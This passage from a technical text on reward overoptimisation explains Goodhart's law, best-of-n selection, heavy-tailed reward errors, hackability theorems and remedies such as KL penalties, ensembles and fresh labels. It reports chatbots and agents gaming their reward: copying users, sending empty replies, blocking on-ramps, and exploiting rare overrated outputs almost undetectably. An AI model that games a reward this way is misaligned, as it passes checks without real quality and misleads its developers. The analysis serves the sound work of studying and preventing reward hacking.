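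A second useful control would be to repeat the training with the same passages and number of updates, but treat a randomly selected continuation as the preferred one. Any remaining gain could not come from recognising true continuations. Li and colleagues ran a version of this control when they trained a chatbot on pairs of its own captions. The share of captions that mentioned objects absent from the image fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a scorer picked the pairs and to 41.2% when the pairs were random, so random choices produced 3.4 of the 5.6 points of improvement.

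Isolating the effect of instruction tuning requires training the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same web text and testing how well each judges the answers before and after. If the text helps the base version much more, it mostly replaces what instruction tuning would have taught. The safety results after preference training suggest this, since the base model with web text gained about as much as the instruction-tuned one.

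## Why a score that agrees with people can fail when it is maximised

USR's retrieval score and AutoJudge both agreed fairly well with human raters, yet the chatbots that learned to maximise them copied the user or sent empty messages. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law does not specify how far a score can be optimised before it fails. In the simplest model, even a weak score stays useful however hard a developer selects on it, so the failures must come from differences between real scores and that model.

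### What selection gains from a weak score

Suppose a reply's score $S$ is its quality $Q$ plus an error $E$. Quality has mean 0 and variance 1, the error has mean 0 and variance $v$, and both are normally distributed and independent of each other. The correlation between score and quality is then $\rho = 1/\sqrt{1+v}$. Among replies with the score $s$, the average quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{1+v} = \rho^2 s$$

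Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula as their simplest case of Goodhart's law. It also gives the benefit of best-of-$n$ selection. Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The scores have a standard deviation of $1/\rho$, so the highest of $n$ scores averages $m_n/\rho$, and the expected quality of the selected reply is

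$$\rho^2 \times \frac{m_n}{\rho} = \rho\, m_n$$

For $n = 100$, $m_n$ is about 2.51. A scorer with a correlation of 0.4 therefore selects replies that are on average $0.4 \times 2.51 \approx 1.0$ standard deviation better than a random reply. A reply of that quality beats about 84% of the chatbot's replies, which is a large gain from a weak score.

The score greatly exaggerates the gain. A correlation of 0.4 means an error variance of 5.25, and the winning score averages 6.27, of which 1.00 is quality and 5.27 is error. A developer who watched only the score would expect far too much, but the selected replies would still be good. In this model, selecting from more replies always improves quality, though by less and less, and with $n = 10{,}000$ the gain is 1.54.

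The correlation in this formula is taken across a single chatbot's replies to a single context. Most correlations in earlier sections pool many contexts and several chatbots, which can make them much higher. If a chatbot's replies to a context are all about equally good, an improvement of one standard deviation is also small.

### Same correlation, different results

Under the normal model, very large errors are practically impossible and errors are unrelated to quality. The table shows the expected quality of the selected reply when these assumptions are dropped one at a time. The examples are invented, and all have a Pearson correlation of 0.40 between score and quality.

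| Errors | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 1{,}000$ | $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| Rare but very large | 1.53 | 2.39 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Normal, plus one overrated bad reply | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.89 | −1.33 |

In the second row, the score is exactly right for 999 replies in 1,000, and the other one has a random error with a standard deviation of about 72. Selection works very well until $n$ is large enough to include such replies regularly. After that, the selected reply is mostly the one with the largest error, and it is hardly better than a random reply. The scorer's Spearman correlation would be above 0.99, so it would look nearly perfect in an ordinary test.

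In the third row, one reply in 10,000 is very bad, with a quality of −3, but scores higher than practically any other. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the probability that best-of-$n$ selection returns a particular reply as $F^n - (F^-)^n$. Here $F$ is the probability that a random reply scores no higher than this one, and $F^-$ is the probability that a random reply scores strictly lower. For the overrated reply, this probability is $1 - 0.9999^n$, which is 1% for $n = 100$ and 63% for $n = 10{,}000$. A test on 600 rated replies would miss it 94% of the time.

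RL can reach such replies more easily than selection can, because it changes how often the chatbot produces them. A reply that the starting chatbot would write once in a billion attempts can become common after many small updates that each raise the reward. This is why AutoJudge's correlation of 0.573 did not indicate a problem with empty replies.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages a policy from moving far from the starting chatbot, which should keep it away from strange texts. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$:

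$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(E > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

Suppose the starting chatbot gets a reward above $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion replies. If a new policy produces them once in 100 replies and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15 from the starting chatbot. If it instead produces rewards above 100,000 once in 10,000 replies, the average again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0024. Even higher rewards, produced even more rarely, give the same rise with less divergence. The policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence, and users see no benefit because nearly all the replies are the same as before.

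This method doesn't work when errors are normally distributed, because extreme rewards are so rare that making them more frequent requires a large divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

Independence is essential. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only replies within one standard deviation of the average have any error at all. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling replies with large errors. Expected quality approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter and can't go higher. (A footnote in the paper gives the limit as 0, but among the middling replies the best ones still have an advantage.)

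Kwa and colleagues also used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chatbot. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, at a divergence of 13.35. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual cause of failure in such models, although the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the more common problem is dependence between error and quality, as in the third row of the table.

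### When the score leaves something out

A score can also fail because it doesn't measure something people value. In the pharmacy example, a scorer trained on random negatives gave the true and false closing times the same score, so it would not penalise a change that made replies more relevant but less true.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that maximising a proxy that depends on only some of the relevant features can make the true reward arbitrarily low, according to the summary in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). The result requires decreasing marginal utility, so that each further improvement in a feature is worth less than the last, and increasing opportunity cost, so that each further improvement takes more away from the other features.

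Suppose a chatbot has 100 words to answer a medical question. It uses $x$ words for the answer and $y = 100 - x$ for warnings. The reply is worth $\ln x + \ln y$ to the user, but the proxy score counts only $\ln x$, so it rises with every word moved from the warnings to the answer. The true value also rises at first, from 7.38 at 20 words of answer to 7.82 at 50. It then falls to 6.80 at 90 words and 4.60 at 99, and continues to fall without limit as $y$ approaches zero.

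The proxy and the true value rise together over the first part of this path, so a test on replies that contain few words of answer would show excellent agreement between them.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Even a proxy that ranks all replies correctly can mislead training. Suppose replies A, B and C have true values of 3, 2 and 0, and proxy values of 3, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives B averages 2 in true value and 1 in proxy value. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the average proxy value but lowers the average true value.

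Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the policies' expected total rewards under the two functions. Their main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an *open set*, which roughly means some policy together with every slightly altered version of it. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the set identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

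In the example, the rankings are identical only if B's proxy value lies exactly two thirds of the way from C's to A's. Ordering the replies correctly is not enough, because policies can mix them. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition, requiring that the vectors describing how often each policy visits each state and action do not all lie on one line.

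The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but training may never make that change, or the loss may be tiny. The definition also counts a proxy as hackable when it gives an excellent policy a low value, where the only harm would be missing that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

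### A guarantee based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward, the kind of agreement that researchers measure. A reward $\tilde R$ is an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions of a *base policy*, such as the chatbot before RL. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. A proxy is hackable if reward hacking occurs with a policy that is optimal for it.

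One example is a traffic simulator in which a few cars drive autonomously. When all cars drive normally, journeys are short when the average speed is high. But when the autonomous cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Their theorem gives a minimum improvement for any policy that only does things the base policy also does sometimes. Let $g$ be the policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde g$ its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

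$$g \ge \frac{\tilde g - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The term $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the policies' *occupancy measures*, which give how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. For single replies, the occupancy measure is how often each reply follows each context.

The remedy, which follows from the formula, is to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a larger penalty when the correlation is low. This penalises improbable text much more than a KL penalty does. If the new policy makes a reply a million times as probable as before, the reply has a weight of $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ in the KL divergence but about a million in the chi-squared divergence.

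The guarantee is very conservative. For best-of-$n$ selection among replies to one context, $\chi^2$ is $n^2/(2n-1) - 1$, and with normally distributed scores the proxy rises by $m_n$ standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.4, the theorem guarantees an improvement only for $n = 2$ and $n = 3$. At a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee holds up to some $n$ between 50 and 60. Under the normal model, the improvement at a correlation of 0.4 and $n = 100$ was a full standard deviation. The theorem can't guarantee that because it has to hold for every pattern of errors with the same correlation, including those where a bad reply is overrated.

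Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. In the one with a language model, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one the proxy. The starting model scored 16.37 on the true reward. RL without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while RL with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Having a penalty clearly mattered, but the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL results across repeated runs (0.27). The chi-squared results varied less.

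### A reward model in place of people

Measuring how quality changes during optimisation takes a very large number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced human raters with a *gold* reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

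They plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ selection the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.6 for $n = 100$. Two curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold score rise faster at the start, and a larger $\beta$ makes further optimisation lower it more. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score under best-of-$n$ selection peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 replies per prompt. It returns to its starting value at $d = 5$. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the height of the peak and the value of $d$ at which it occurs.

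The normal model explains the first term. At a correlation of 0.4, its predicted gain $\rho\,m_n$ stays close to $0.53\,d$ for all $n$ from 10 to 10,000, so it is nearly linear in $d$. The model has no counterpart to the second term. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. That prediction is much better evidence for the curve than a good fit to existing data. The RL curve is less certain near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

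As the proxy models grew larger, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Quadrupling the training data also helped substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance.

A 6B policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2B one because it started with better answers, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ selection to achieve the same improvement, so the same KL value can mean very different amounts of optimisation for the two methods.

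### What the 2026 experiments add

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a model in which each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can raise the expected gold reward by more than

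$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, a larger divergence is useless without more data. The benefit of data also grows very slowly. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy and labels without noise, the peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), against 0.571 for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ reached 0.990, so for this proxy the data show that the peak grows slowly with $M$ but do not establish the exact formula. The theory also assumes a proxy that makes ideal use of the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy can stop helping but never does harm,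 so the formula describes the height of the peak but does not explain the decline after it.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested directly whether a judge that agrees better with the gold model is also a better reward. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as the better one. They used it to label further pairs and trained smaller judges on those labels. Some of these judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

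Each small judge was then used to train a chatbot to write stories. The chatbot wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and the chatbot was trained on the pair with DPO, as in the WildReward experiment.

On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size, but they were usually worse as rewards. In seven of eight matched settings, the chatbot trained by the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three. In one series, a reasoning judge was a better reward after 250 training steps, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than after 300 steps, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

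The cause is uncertain because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained. The intervals for the difference in peak exclude zero in only five of the eight settings. Raychev and colleagues add that other researchers had already found that accuracy on fixed data poorly predicts results after optimisation, so the general finding doesn't rest on this experiment alone.

Larger judges gave better results, as Gao and colleagues found in 2022, even when the judge was larger than the chatbot it trained. With reasoning judges, larger chatbots peaked sooner. The 8B chatbot peaked after about 130 steps, the 4B one after about 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run. This may mean that more capable chatbots find a judge's weaknesses faster. It doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' findings, because they measured KL divergence rather than steps.

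### The gold model is also a proxy

In all these experiments, "true" quality is the output of another network. If a policy exploits an error that the proxy and the gold model share, the gold score keeps rising and the policy appears to improve. Shared errors are likely, because the proxies learn from the gold model's labels and often come from the same family of language models. Gao and colleagues warn that their set-up also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

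Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a language model on their "true" reward for comparison, because they had found that a model could hack that reward too if it was optimised enough.

The gold judge of Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of held-out pairs, all written by people, but its verdicts on a chatbot's stories are harder to trust. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the chatbot's best-rated stage began with the same line. Like BlenderBot's fixed replies, this repetition cannot be detected by a judge that sees only two stories at a time. When a different language model compared the best stories from the two kinds of judge, those from the verdict-only judge won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

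### What each remedy can fix

The remedies address different failures, so a developer has to know which one is likely.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| KL or chi-squared penalty | Drift towards text the starting chatbot would rarely write | Errors on ordinary replies |
| Early stopping | The decline after the peak | The height of the peak |
| Ensemble of reward models | Errors that differ from one model to the next | Errors the models share |
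| Fresh labels on the policy's outputs | New kinds of reply that the reward model has never seen | Whatever the labels don't measure |

The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. They prevented a collapse in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, but Gao and colleagues found that a penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, without improving it at any given divergence. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. In DPO, a coefficient also called $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Raychev and colleagues tried five values, and the one that constrained the chatbot least gave the highest gold ratings. However, those runs lasted only 260 steps, which may have been too short for the damage to appear.

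If a penalty works mainly like early stopping, it is simpler to stop training early. It is hard to know when to stop because the proxy score keeps rising after quality has started to fall, so someone has to rate a sample of replies at intervals during training. Stopping late did less harm with the verdict-only judges, whose chatbots lost an average of 60 Elo points between the peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for the reasoning judges' chatbots.

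An ensemble combines the scores of several trained reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. Under the averaging formula from the section on new data, five scorers that each correlate at 0.4 with quality, and whose errors are independent, reach 0.70 together. Best-of-100 selection would then gain 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for a single scorer. If the scorers correlate at 0.8 with each other, the ensemble reaches only 0.44. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies the method in the set-up of Gao and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, as one would expect if the models share some of their errors.

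The most direct way to handle replies that nobody has rated before is to collect new labels for them. Gao and colleagues calculate that alternating $k$ times between collecting new labels and optimising raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. They extrapolated this from their RL curve, assuming that the coefficients stay the same in every round, and didn't run the experiment. Some practical evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose caption scorer, trained on a model's own mistakes, reduced mentions of absent objects more than scorers trained on edited captions did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows theoretically that, under its assumptions, maximising the repaired reward can't leave a policy worse than the one it started from.

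The new labels have to come from outside the reward that the policy is exploiting. Raychev and colleagues labelled new stories throughout training, but the same fixed judge supplied every label, and the gold ratings still fell after the peak. Human labels avoid that problem but can miss other faults. If users approve of flattery, they will approve of it in the latest replies too, and only a separate check of whether the replies are true would reveal the problem.
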